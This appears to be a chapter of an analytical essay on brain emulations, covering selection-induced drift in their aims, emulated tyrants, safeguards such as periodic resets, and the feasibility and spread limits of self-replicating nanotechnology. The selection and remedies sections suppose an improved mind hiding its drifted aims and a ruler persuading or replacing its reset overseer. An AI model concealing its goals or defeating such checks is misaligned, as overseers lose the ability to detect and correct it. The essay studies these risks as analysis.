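### Selection for intelligence

A project could also make its emulations more intelligent by trial and selection, which Shulman suggested for producing better workers. It would make small random changes to many copies, keep the cleverest and repeat. The tests would select for ability, and the copies' aims could change along the way.

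Repeatedly selecting emulations for ability can also change their aims. Both can be measured in standard deviations of the variation that one round of changes produces. The best of 1,000 copies would be about 3.2 units above average in ability. If aims are unrelated to ability, the winner's aims would typically be about one unit from where they began. After ten rounds, ability would have risen by 32 units, while aims would typically have moved by about 3.2, because random steps partly cancel. But if clever copies also tend to be slightly more indifferent to other people, with a correlation of only 0.1, selection would add another 3.2 units of indifference over those ten rounds.

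Suppose the project also screens for aims, so that in each round it keeps the ten copies whose aims seem to have changed least and picks the most able of those. The gain in ability falls from 3.2 units a round to about 1.5. Even if scores on the test of aims correlate at 0.9 with the copies' true aims, random drift still builds up to about 1.4 units over ten rounds. Screening would therefore slow the drift without stopping it, and the project would give up more than half its progress in ability.

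This assumes that the effects simply add together, which they may not. An improved copy might soon be clever enough to work out how to improve itself without further drift, and longer gaps between rounds would give it more time to do so. But a copy whose aims had already drifted would want to protect its new aims, and would be clever enough to hide them.

### Competition with nobody in charge

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked what might happen if instead nobody ruled and many uploads competed freely. He described two ways evolution could remove what people value even while technology and wealth kept growing.

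In one scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs. An upload that needs arithmetic only occasionally can hire a program that does it better. It might do the same with language, planning and other tasks, and competitors who kept doing this work themselves would have higher costs. Eventually there might be a vast economy of such programs in which nobody was conscious.

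In the other scenario, competition eliminates fun. Bostrom suggested that people developed humour, art, dancing and idle talk partly because these are hard to fake, and so signal a healthy mind. Uploads that could inspect each other directly would not need these signals, so those that worked all the time would outcompete those that still made time for such activities.

How soon this could happen depends on the growth rate. Suppose a lineage that keeps its hobbies grows 2% more slowly than one without them, and the two start out equal. After 50 doublings, the lineage without hobbies is twice as large, and after 500 it is about a thousand times as large. Those 500 doublings would take 42 years if the economy doubled every month, as Hanson assumes for his emulations, and 10,000 years if it doubled every 20 years.

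Hanson gave a reason to doubt that emulations would lose consciousness early. When a reader of Caplan's review on Econlib suggested removing an emulation's self-awareness but keeping its intellect, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a separate part of the brain that one could cut out to do this. An emulated brain's abilities are probably too tangled for a firm to replace them one at a time, at least at first. Hobbies seem easier to eliminate, since an employer can choose people who have few of them.

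Like Shulman, Bostrom looked to a singleton to control this kind of evolution, and he thought nothing less could do so reliably. But a singleton set up to preserve humor might itself turn out to be bad.

### Why a bad outcome could last

Totalitarian governments have not lasted long. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), asked whether this was inherent or luck. Hitler lost a war after twelve years in power. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China loosened its controls after Mao. Caplan concluded that succession was the key to a regime's survival, but that isolation was not a safe way to manage succession, because a state with freer neighbours falls behind unless it exposes its future leaders to outside influences.

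He therefore saw two great dangers: "anything that helps solve the problem of succession" and movement towards world government. An emulated ruler could bring about both. It wouldn't age, and if it died in a coup or became more lenient, its guards could restore it from an earlier saved state. Once it ruled the world, its successors would have no freer country to learn from.

Living longer would not be enough to keep a dictator in power indefinitely. A reply to *Forever Leaders*, a forum post about dictators and life extension, cites data suggesting that immortal dictators would rule for only four more years on average, because something other than natural death usually ends their rule. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, foreign enemies and resistance at home have brought such regimes down. The four-year figure comes from a world with both threats. A ruler with near-total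 surveillance, guards copied from one loyalist and no foreign rivals would have removed most of what made the figure so low.

In his 2008 chapter, which he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. According to 80,000 Hours, he raised this to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number does not fall. These are guesses, and he did not base them on emulation. But the first conditional estimate is 250 times the second, which shows how heavily he relied on other countries as a safeguard.

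80,000 Hours roughly estimated, mainly with AI in mind, that there is about a 0.3% chance of somebody establishing permanent rule in the next century. It multiplied a 25% chance that technology makes such rule possible by a 25% chance that somebody tries and a 5% chance that they succeed. The last figure would need to be higher if one emulation project were already far ahead. Raising it to 50% makes the total about 3%.

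### A cruel ruler or an indifferent machine

Some people think an emulated human tyrant could be worse than an AI that wiped everyone out. An indifferent AI might kill people because they were in its way, but it would have no interest in their suffering. A human mind can want revenge, or enjoy having people at its mercy. If the tyrant's victims were emulations too, it could restore them after each death, and by running them at 1,000 times normal speed it could put them through about 42 days of pain in an hour.

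In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan argues that the brutality of twentieth-century totalitarian governments was mainly meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants, and that only a small fraction of it was necessary to keep those governments in power. A ruler with a workforce of loyal copies would have less need to change people in this way. It might leave biological people alone, but it would also have no practical reason to keep them alive.

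Emulated workers could be in more danger than biological people. Hanson expects employers to use pain rarely, since they rarely use it in advanced jobs today. Caplan answered that workers today can quit. He thought fear of execution was a very effective motivator for Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit. Copies who belonged to their employer would be in the same position as those scientists.

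Comparing emulations with designed AI is complicated because a failed attempt to build a kind AI might not produce an indifferent one. An AI that cared about keeping people alive but did not understand what made their lives good could also cause an outcome worse than extinction. Whether emulated or designed, minds with partly human aims can go wrong in more ways than minds with no human aims.

How much this should count against emulations depends on the odds. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a decent world 1 and a hell −x. If 99 in 100 human-derived rulers would leave a decent world and the other would create a hell, a human-derived ruler is better than extinction on average as long as x is less than 99. Nobody knows the real odds or the real value of x, but few people are sadists, and a project that took any care in choosing whom to emulate could exclude the obvious ones. The case for preferring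 human-derived rulers on average therefore seems fairly good, though it is much weaker for someone who mainly wants to avoid the very worst outcomes.

### What the remedies miss

No single precaution covers all six causes of failure.

| Cause | Choosing the subject carefully | Long testing at low speed | Periodic reset | Scanning many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad or corruptible subject | Excludes obvious cases | Cannot imitate real power | Limits the time power has to corrupt | Lets others restrain a bad one |
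| Errors in the copy | No help | Catches errors that show up during the test | Stops errors growing, but keeps the original fault | No help if all share one faulty program |
| Gaps filled by machine learning | No help | Catches some divergence | Limits divergence | Little help |
| Long subjective time | Some people cope better | Covers only the length of the test | Works well, but erases experience | Provides company |
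| Selection for intelligence | Gives a better starting point | Catches visible changes in aims | Also undoes the improvement | Keeps unaltered minds as judges |
| Competition | No help | No help | Puts those who use it at a disadvantage | Could add competitors |

Resetting the ruler to a saved version looks like the strongest remedy, but somebody has to order it. A ruler who has changed may not want to go back, and after 10,000 years may regard the saved version as an ignorant child. An unaltered copy could control the reset, as long as the ruler never found a way to persuade or replace it. The copy would also have to run fast enough to notice a change in time. If it ran at ordinary human speed and checked once a day, a ruler running 1,000 times faster would live through nearly three years between checks.

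Scanning many people protects against abuse only if power stays balanced among them. If 1% of people would abuse great power, a group of 1,000 will almost certainly include some who would, but the other 990 or so can outvote them. That protection fails if members can copy themselves freely. One emulation that doubles its numbers ten times has 1,024 copies, more than all the others together. To prevent this, the group would need to give each member a fixed share of hardware and have some way to check that nobody was cheating.

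Testing also takes time. A rival that skipped the two-year trial would gain two years, and Hanson doubted that the leading project would be much more than one year ahead.

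## How fast minds might develop molecular nanotechnology

To an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person, a robot arm that takes one second to move seems to take nearly 17 minutes. The emulation would spend most of its time waiting for equipment built for humans, so it would have a strong reason to want faster equipment. This incentive is the main link writers draw between fast minds and molecular nanotechnology.

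In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky responded to people who think a fast mind poses little threat because it can act only as quickly as the human hands that work for it. He asked readers to imagine a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that move at microns a second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms. At a millionfold speed-up, they would have about 19,500 subjective years to think about it in each outside week.

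His chapter is about AI, but the argument depends only on speed, so it also applies to emulations. The argument is much weaker at the speeds that known hardware could support. To an emulation running at five times human speed, the one-second movement seems to take five seconds, which is tedious but gives it little reason to develop a new way of manufacturing. A project with slow emulations would want nanotechnology for the reasons any government might, such as weapons, and to build computers that could run its emulations faster.

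### Why smaller machines work faster

At a fixed speed, a shorter arm makes more movements a second:

movements per second = speed ÷ distance moved

A small machine's parts can move about as fast as those of a large machine made of the same material, because the stress in a moving part depends on its density and the square of its speed, not its length. Drexler, in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, therefore treats operating frequency as inversely proportional to size. The table assumes that each arm moves its own length at one metre a second.

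| Length of arm | Movements a second | How long one seems at k = 1,000 | How long one seems at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 millimetre | 1,000 | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 1 micrometre | 1 million | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| 100 nanometres | 10 million | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |

To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a millimetre-long arm would seem about as quick as a human arm seems to a person. The wish to avoid long waits is therefore a reason to build small machines in general, and engineers can already make moving parts much smaller than a millimetre. The reason to build at the molecular scale is that atoms of one kind are identical and available everywhere. Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine able to assemble them could build more machines without the factories that normally supply precise components.

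Drexler designed an arm of this kind in *Nanosystems* (1992). It is 100 nanometres long and has about four million atoms, not counting its base and controls, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. Drexler calculated that it could do about a million operations a second, a tenth of what the simple rule allows at one metre a second. Some enzymes work that fast. Freitas and Merkle quote his comparison with carbonic anhydrase, which processes almost a million molecules a second but carries out only one simple reaction.

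Small machines also produce more for their weight. An arm a thousandth as long handles parts with a billionth of the volume, a thousand times as often, so it moves a millionth as much material. A billion such arms fit in the space of the original, and together they move a thousand times as much material as it did.

A single arm would be too slow to make anything visible. Freitas and Merkle note that a cubic centimetre holds 10²¹ parts of one cubic nanometre each. An arm placing a million parts a second would need 32 million years to assemble them. A factory therefore needs vast numbers of arms, and the only practical way to get them is for arms to help make more arms. Zyvex Labs, which works on atomically precise manufacturing, expects that getting so many arms to work in parallel will take at least as much development as the first arm.

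Larger machines would then join the small parts into bigger ones. Drexler calculates that if each stage joins a thousand pieces, ten stages are enough to get from molecules to a car. The last stages use large, slow machinery, so he expects the whole factory to produce material about as fast as final assembly in an ordinary factory. Even so, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, in their chapter of the book Bostrom and Cirkovic edited, think a desktop nanofactory could copy itself within hours or days.

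### Which stages are thinking

A project would have to get from today's laboratories to that nanofactory. Speeding up its researchers helps with some stages much more than others.

| Stage | What fast thinking speeds up | What still takes outside time | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and simulation | Devising and analysing designs | Long computer runs and measurements to check them | Many calculations for stiff carbon structures |
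| First tools | Choosing what to try | Making and testing the tools | Scanning probes and simple molecular machines |
| Positional assembly | Planning steps and interpreting failures | Nearly everything else | Small patterns of atoms and short molecular chains |
| Working nanofactory | Overall design and control software | Building it and finding faults | Nobody has built one |
| Library of designs | Nearly everything | Testing, which a nanofactory would make quick | A few products on paper |

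The last stage, designing products for a nanofactory to build, suits fast minds best. Phoenix and Treder expect that a designer with a nanofactory could have a new product within hours of finishing the design, at no more than the cost of mass production. They think most of the effort in developing weapons that respond to their surroundings would go into software. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would do a year's programming in under nine hours.

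Theory looks like the next best option, but Drexler describes a tradeoff between structures that are easy to simulate and those that are easy to make. Stiff structures with dense networks of strong bonds are fairly easy to simulate, because small errors in the calculated forces don't change how the structures behave, but they are among the hardest to make. Chemists can make floppy molecules such as proteins much more easily, but it is harder to predict how these fold and stick together. So if uploads spent a thousand years on theory, their results would be most reliable for machines that nobody can yet build.

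Even for stiff structures, researchers can disagree about what a simulation shows. In 2004 David Mann and colleagues simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. One version pulled the pair back up in four trials out of five, and another failed every time. In a later simulation, the first version worked every time. More calculation might settle which result is right, but an experiment would be more convincing.

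Yudkowsky imagined a much shorter path for a superhumanly fast mind. It would learn to design proteins for particular jobs, have existing laboratories make them, and use them as a crude first machine for building better machines. He guessed this might take about a week, but stressed that he had made the scenario up.

Part of his first step has since happened. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became good at predicting protein shapes, and other AI systems can now design new proteins. Drexler, who had proposed a route through protein engineering in 1981, wrote in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024) that the obstacle had "melted away", but he still expected a long series of developments through several more generations of materials and devices. Six years after AlphaFold 2, nobody has used proteins to build a programmable assembler. Human researchers are much slower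 than the mind Yudkowsky imagined, but their experience suggests that protein folding was only one of many obstacles.

### What laboratories have built

In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms across a cold nickel surface to spell "IBM", using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a needle ending in a single atom. It took 22 hours. In 2003 a Japanese team removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. This was closer to Drexler's proposal because silicon atoms, unlike xenon atoms, bond strongly to their neighbours.

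Researchers now use scanning probes to make working electronics. Taylor Stock and colleagues (2024) placed single arsenic atoms in silicon with a 97% success rate, each within four atomic sites of its target. In December 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing described an 11-qubit quantum processor that uses nine phosphorus atoms, positioned with the help of a scanning probe. Drexler's arm has about four million atoms, far more than researchers placed in these devices, where the surrounding silicon crystal provides most of the structure.

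If each step succeeds 97% of the time, a product that needs a thousand steps has practically no chance of coming out perfect. The table compares this with a ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in cells, and with Drexler's design.

| Device | Operations a second | Errors | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning probe placing arsenic, 2024 | Far fewer than 1 | 3 in 100 | Practically none |
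| Bacterial ribosome | 15 to 20 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 37% to 90% |
| Drexler's proposed machinery | About 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁵, by calculation | Almost certain |

A machine building a four-million-atom arm one atom at a time would need an error rate of at most about one in 38 million steps to have a 90% chance of getting every atom right. That is about a million times better than the arsenic result. A design that tolerates some errors, or a way to find and correct them, would lower the requirement.

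Chemists have also built molecular machines that float in liquid. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made one that joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. It could add three amino acids and took 12 hours to add each one. In 2016 the group made an arm that picks up a small molecule and puts it down two nanometres away. Between 79% and 85% of the molecules arrived. Changes in the liquid's acidity drive the arm, so every arm in the flask makes the same movement at once.

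Enzo Kopperger and colleagues (2018) made a faster arm out of DNA. It is 25 nanometres long, and electric fields move it to a chosen position within milliseconds. By the size rule, an arm that short should make 40 million movements a second, tens of thousands of times more than this one. But the rule assumes no resistance, and a DNA arm has to push through water while water molecules knock it about. So the first machines on the protein and DNA route would probably be far slower than Drexler's figures, and reaching his speeds would require stiff machines that work in a vacuum or gas.

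Protein design has improved fastest. Martin Pacesa and colleagues (2025) tested an AI method for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. On average, 46% of the designs worked, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the target. Designers once had to test thousands of candidates to find one that worked. Anna Lauko and colleagues (2025) designed enzymes that split a test molecule about as efficiently as a typical natural enzyme acts on its own target, although they chose a test molecule that splits easily. The design of moving parts has progressed less. In 2022, Alexis Courbet and colleagues designed protein axles that sit inside protein rings, but the parts turn back and forth at random and have no motor to drive them.

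### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of Drexler's proposals was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. In 2001 he raised two problems with robots that assemble things atom by atom. He called the first the "fat fingers" problem. When one atom forms a bond, the atoms around it shift too, so the robot would have to control all of them, and there isn't room for that many fingers. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom a robot was trying to put down might stick to them.

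Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. In his designs, a device holds a reactive molecule and presses it against the right spot on a larger structure, where it reacts. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares this to holding two parts in your hands so that they join the way you want when they touch. Enzymes and ribosomes show that such precise chemistry is possible.

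Smalley took up the comparison when the two men debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. He wrote that if the machine works like an enzyme, it needs water, and can then make only the kinds of things that living cells make, not steel or a silicon chip. Drexler replied that his factories would work without a liquid, with conveyors bringing the molecules and machinery positioning them. He also argued, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, that uncoordinated science projects would never achieve molecular manufacturing, because it needs parts that engineers have designed to work together.

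Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. But ribosomes only show that a machine can join 20 kinds of building block with one kind of bond, in water, and they make errors. In *For FAI*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a biologist estimated that about 10% of the large proteins in a human body have an amino acid out of place. Cells survive by constantly spending energy on repair. The biologist expected artificial systems to be powerful but to have similar limits, far short of full control over every atom. Another participant replied that jets don't resemble birds, and that evolution had never tried most possible designs. The biologist answered that jets depend on concentrated fuel and a large industry, neither of which a self-copying machine would necessarily have.

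The sticking problem has turned out to be partly real. In Mann's simulations, the carbon atoms often stayed on the tool, and two tools that touched could fuse. Careful design may solve this for particular reactions, but each reaction needs its own solution.

A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's calculations in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, or the range of things they could make, and recommended experiments. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, also wrote that the technology might not be feasible.

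### Ten months on a diamond surface

Freitas and Merkle set up the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to build what Drexler had described. They chose diamond and similar materials for their stiffness. They planned to assemble complex structures using many tools at once by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Nearly everyone involved worked on theory. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had joined after publicly arguing against the idea, led the only experimental group.

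Moriarty's group began in 2008 and gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurred images. The researchers had to see the surface atom by atom before they could do chemistry on it with a probe, and seeing it required a clean probe tip. On silicon they could restore a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so each time they had to move the probe to a piece of metal, repair the tip and move it back. They switched to silicon, where they flipped pairs of atoms back and forth using mechanical force.

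A computational physicist told this story in a 2023 critique of "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's phrase for microscopic machines that would copy themselves using sunlight and air. The physicist found no scientific literature under that name, and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off, and said that nobody had yet used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Enthusiasts have also made poor forecasts, such as Yudkowsky's in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010.

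The 60-year figure depends on how little work is being done. A field with only one experimental group working on its central problem will move slowly regardless of the physics, and a government that funded a hundred groups would speed it up even without emulations. There has been some progress on the tip problem. *Inverted-mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a method in which molecules fixed to a silicon surface produce an image of the probe's tip and can then pull single hydrogen atoms from the tip.

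Diamond may also be the wrong target. In the discussion after the critique, one reader gave even odds that a million cooperating superintelligences could develop powerful self-copying nanotechnology within a few years, but only about 5% that it would consist of diamond-like material. The critic thought that experiments would still slow them down, since somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. Neither had much evidence for a number, and the reader's odds were for superintelligences, which would be more capable than fast-running humans.

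### Faults that nobody notices

Yudkowsky takes molecular nanotechnology more seriously than most people do, but in 2008 he wrote that Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* were properly cautious everywhere except on debugging. Drexler assumed that when a component fails, it does so visibly, immediately and without side effects.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Even with one error in 10¹⁵ operations, a machine that placed them one at a time would make about 50 billion mistakes. If each mistake only stops one tiny device, a spare can take over, and the factory loses almost nothing. Drexler's summary lists tolerance of defects and radiation damage among a factory's requirements.

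Suppose instead that a damaged arm keeps running and attaches every part slightly askew. It could make a million bad joints in a second. Some of these would end up inside other arms, which might then produce bad parts too. Or a loose fragment might react with nearby machinery. Engineers would see only that the output was poor, and would have to find the cause among trillions of devices too small to see with an ordinary microscope.

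Yudkowsky compared nanotechnology with software. Programmers control every bit in a computer, but it takes millions of programmers to make computers do what people want. He expected design and debugging to stay difficult even after manufacturing became easy. This was his main reason for thinking that nanotechnology might arrive gradually, with no country suddenly far ahead.

Fast emulations would shorten part of this work. Once they had the data, they could go through possible causes almost instantly, as it would seem to outsiders. Collecting the data would be slower because, although the machines might run a test in a microsecond, a scanning probe can take minutes to image a tiny patch of surface.

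### How much of the delay speed could remove

Fast minds would still have to wait for experiments, and the length of that wait depends mostly on how many experiments have to happen one after another. Suppose each round takes two weeks in the laboratory, and human researchers then spend a month working out what to do next.

| Rounds needed in sequence | Human speed | k = 5 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
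| 10 | 1.2 years | 7 months | 5 months |
| 50 | 6 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 500 | 60 years | 27 years | 19 years |

Five hundred rounds would take 60 years, which happens to be the critic's guess. Most of the gain comes from the first fivefold speed-up, as with the ten-year project considered earlier.

Reducing the number of rounds would help much more. At k = 1,000, the team would have 38 subjective years during every two weeks of laboratory work to study the last result and plan the next test. They might learn as much from 50 rounds as people do from 500, and finish in two years. At k = 5, they would have ten subjective weeks, about as long as a careful human team might take.

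Yudkowsky's one-week scenario leaves time for perhaps two rounds of three days each. To succeed in that time, nearly everything would have to work on the first try. This is hard to believe, because even after decades of research and with good AI tools, about half of new protein designs fail at the fairly simple task of sticking to a target. A nanofactory would need a great many different parts to work together, so developing one would probably take at least dozens of rounds, and hundreds would not be surprising.

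The rounds of testing would get shorter as the tools improved. Crude molecular machines might cut a two-week test to a day, and a nanofactory could cut it to hours. Most of the waiting would therefore come early, while the emulations still depended on human technicians and on laboratories built for people. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that some technologies may not advance faster until there is much more physical equipment for experiments.

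Forecasts for the near future vary accordingly. The forum post *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* gives a 1% to 2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI, and predicts clear warning signs long before it does. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop it within a year or two. An Epoch AI article quotes her and calls for more careful thought about such claims.

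Emulations of good human scientists would probably fall between these two cases. If the technology is feasible, a well-funded project with many laboratories and emulations running a thousand times faster than people might develop it in a few years. At five times human speed, a decade or more seems more likely. Both estimates are much longer than the leads Hanson and Shulman discussed. In six months, a project could complete only 13 two-week rounds, however fast its researchers thought.

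## How self-replicating machines could spread out of control, and what limits them

In a 1986 passage from *Engines of Creation*, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler warned about tiny machines that could copy themselves outdoors. He wrote that artificial "plants" might crowd out real ones and cover the land with inedible leaves, and that tough "bacteria" might blow around like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. People came to call this "grey goo". According to the forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, in 1999 Yudkowsky put the chance that nanotechnology would cause human extinction above 70% and expected a catastrophe between 2003 and 2015.

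Discussions of grey goo often mix up an accident, an attack and an arms build-up. In an accident, free-living replicators, which can find their own materials and energy outdoors, escape by mistake. In an attack, somebody builds and releases them on purpose. In an arms build-up, a government has its nanofactories make more nanofactories, then uses them all to make missiles and drones. These weapons can't copy themselves, but there could soon be a great many of them, so an arms build-up doesn't need free-living replicators.

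### Eighty doublings

If a population of replicators has all the food and space it needs, its mass after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ · 2^(t/d)

where M₀ is the starting mass and d is the doubling time. Drexler's example, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also quotes, is a replicator in a bottle of chemicals that makes a copy every 1,000 seconds. If only the original did any copying, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. Because the copies make copies too, there would be over 68 billion.

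Suppose a microgram of replicators grows to 10¹⁵ kg, about the mass of carbon in all living things. This 10²⁴-fold increase takes about 80 doublings.

| Doubling time | One tonne (40 doublings) | A million tonnes (60 doublings) | 10¹⁵ kg (80 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 1.7 days | 2.5 days | 3.3 days |
| A day | 40 days | 60 days | 80 days |
| A month | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |

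The replicators take half the total time to reach a tonne, and a tonne of microscopic machines scattered over a continent would be hard to find. They reach a million tonnes, a millionth of their final mass, after three-quarters of the time. The starting mass matters much less than the doubling time. Starting with a gram, a million times as much, saves only 20 doublings.

### What slows the growth

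*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) is the most detailed study of what would stop this growth. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for eating the environment. He assumed that the smallest workable replicator would have two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer, contain about 70 million atoms in total, and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. With nothing to slow it down, one such machine could convert all living matter into copies of itself in about two hours if each new part starts work before the rest of its machine is complete. If machines have to be finished first, as in the doubling formula, it would take about three hours.

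Energy is one constraint on self-replicating machines. Freitas concentrated on living matter because it supplies both carbon and fuel, while ordinary rock has little of either. A square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter, which contains at least ten times as much usable energy as the visible sunlight that reaches that land in a day.

Scarce elements could slow the replicators further. The designs Freitas examined are 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, but the human body is only 0.2% sulphur. Waiting for enough sulphur would make copying 19 to 41 times slower, so a 100-second doubling could take over an hour. A better design might use less sulphur.

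Replicators also have to reach their food. Freitas calculated that replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one place, but only three days from 100 evenly spaced places. Distance therefore gives much more protection against an accident, which would probably start in one place, than against an attacker who could release replicators in many.

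Copying errors can slow or stop the growth of a population of replicators. The population grows only if the average machine makes more than one working copy before it breaks down. If half the copies fail but their parent machines keep working, each doubling takes 1.7 times as long. A replicator of 70 million atoms would need even greater accuracy than Drexler's four-million-atom arm, unless it could tolerate mistakes. Heat makes errors more likely. By Freitas's figures, one kind of molecular force sensor gives a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at 27 °C and 3% of the time at 227 °C.

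### The heat limit

Freitas thought waste heat would be the tightest limit on replicators that eat living matter. Using Drexler's estimate, he assumed that they would give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built, roughly five times the heat from burning a kilogram of wood. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is therefore

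t = E / (AεσT⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat released during that doubling, A is the Earth's surface area, ε is how well the surface radiates (he used 0.97), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, and S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. With no replicators, the model gives an average temperature of about 8 °C.

Fast replicators would be easy to notice because of the heat they would release. To finish the last doubling in about two weeks, they would have to heat the Earth's whole surface to the boiling point of water, which would also cook their food. Freitas estimated that a spread that warmed the Earth by only about 4 °C would take around 20 months. He considered 4 °C close to what climatologists could detect immediately, and concluded that defenders would have plenty of warning.

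The 20-month figure covers only the last doubling. Once heat limits growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because there is twice as much to build. The heat-limited doublings together therefore take about twice as long as the last one, or a little over three years by his method.

But Freitas's estimate of the heat seems too high. The formula gives 20 months only if E is about 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. Elsewhere in the paper, he calculates that burning all of that matter would release only about 10²³ joules. Half of it is gone by the last doubling, so the replicators can get at most 5 × 10²² joules from the rest. Counting 100 megajoules only for each kilogram of new replicator gives nearly the same figure, because the replicators end up weighing about a quarter as much as the matter they consume. Sunlight could give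 them more energy but would add little heat, because the model already assumes the Earth absorbs all the sunlight that reaches it.

| Average temperature | Last doubling, with Freitas's heat estimate | Last doubling, with the energy left in living matter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming) | 19 months | 2 months |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 11 days |
| 100 °C | 2 weeks | 1.6 days |

With the lower heat estimate, the whole heat-limited phase takes about four months at 4 °C of warming. Freitas left out greenhouse gases, which would increase the warming from a given amount of heat, so spreading at that temperature would take longer.

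A warming of 4 °C is a very lax threshold for detection, so the loss of time matters less than it might seem. In Freitas's model, warming the Earth that much takes about 10¹⁶ watts, some 500 times humanity's total energy use. Scientists now track changes of 0.1 °C in the global average temperature. To stay below that, the replicators would have to take about six years over their last doubling, even with the lower heat estimate. They would then be consuming about 8% of all living matter a year, and Freitas thought natural regrowth might replace between 0.4% and 10%.

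Replicators that wasted very little energy could avoid the heat limit. Drexler thought a sufficiently refined process might release only 0.1 megajoules of heat per kilogram, a thousandth of the usual figure. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and expected machines able to digest every kind of living thing to waste energy.

### Where the two-day figure comes from

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that, by Freitas's calculations, some replicators could spread through the Earth in two days. Freitas's paper gives that figure for a different machine, which he calls "gray dust". It floats in the air, builds itself from the gases around it and runs on sunlight.

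| | Replicators that eat living matter | Gray dust |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Plants, animals and microbes | Carbon dioxide, nitrogen, oxygen and water vapour |
| Energy | Mostly from their food | Sunlight |
| What Freitas timed | The last doubling | Growth from one machine until the dust blocks most direct sunlight |
| Mass at that point | About 10¹⁵ kg | About 4 × 10¹¹ kg |
| His estimate | About 20 months at 4 °C of warming | 2 days |
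| What ends fast growth | Waste heat | Shade from other dust |

Gray dust can spread so quickly because it needs only about 0.1% of the carbon in the air to darken the sky and runs on sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Once the sky is dark, the machines shade one another, so their total mass grows at a steady rate instead of doubling. Freitas estimated that they would need another 72 days to use up the rest of the atmosphere's carbon.

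Two days is also a best case for the dust. It leaves out travel time, and the wind could spread the machines over the Earth that quickly only if they started from nearly 200 evenly spaced places. The estimate also assumes bright sunshine day and night. In the weakest sunlight Freitas considered, 100 watts per square metre, the same growth would take about 11 days. The dust would also be very hard to design. It would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and would need a graphite ultraviolet shield about a hundred times as heavy as the working machinery inside.

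Still, the dust would leave defenders much less time. Freitas calculated that if they first noticed it at 1% of its final density, they would have 3.5 hours before it blocked most of the sunlight. Dust counters that could tell the machines from ordinary dust might detect it at a hundred-millionth of its final density, which would give defenders about 14 hours.

He also described two slower kinds of replicator that don't eat living matter at first. One would grow on the seabed, using methane and dissolved carbon dioxide. Its heat might make it detectable once there were about 20,000 tonnes worldwide, less than a billionth of the carbon available there. The other would live on rock and sunlight, and would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things.

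### Why a factory needs no free-living replicators

Drexler's early proposals relied on small self-copying machines, so it seemed natural to worry that they might copy themselves out of control. In a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers don't need such machines. A nanofactory can hold its molecular tools in fixed positions and supply them with purified chemicals, power and instructions. It can still produce the parts for another factory, so production can grow exponentially, but only while somebody keeps supplying the factories.

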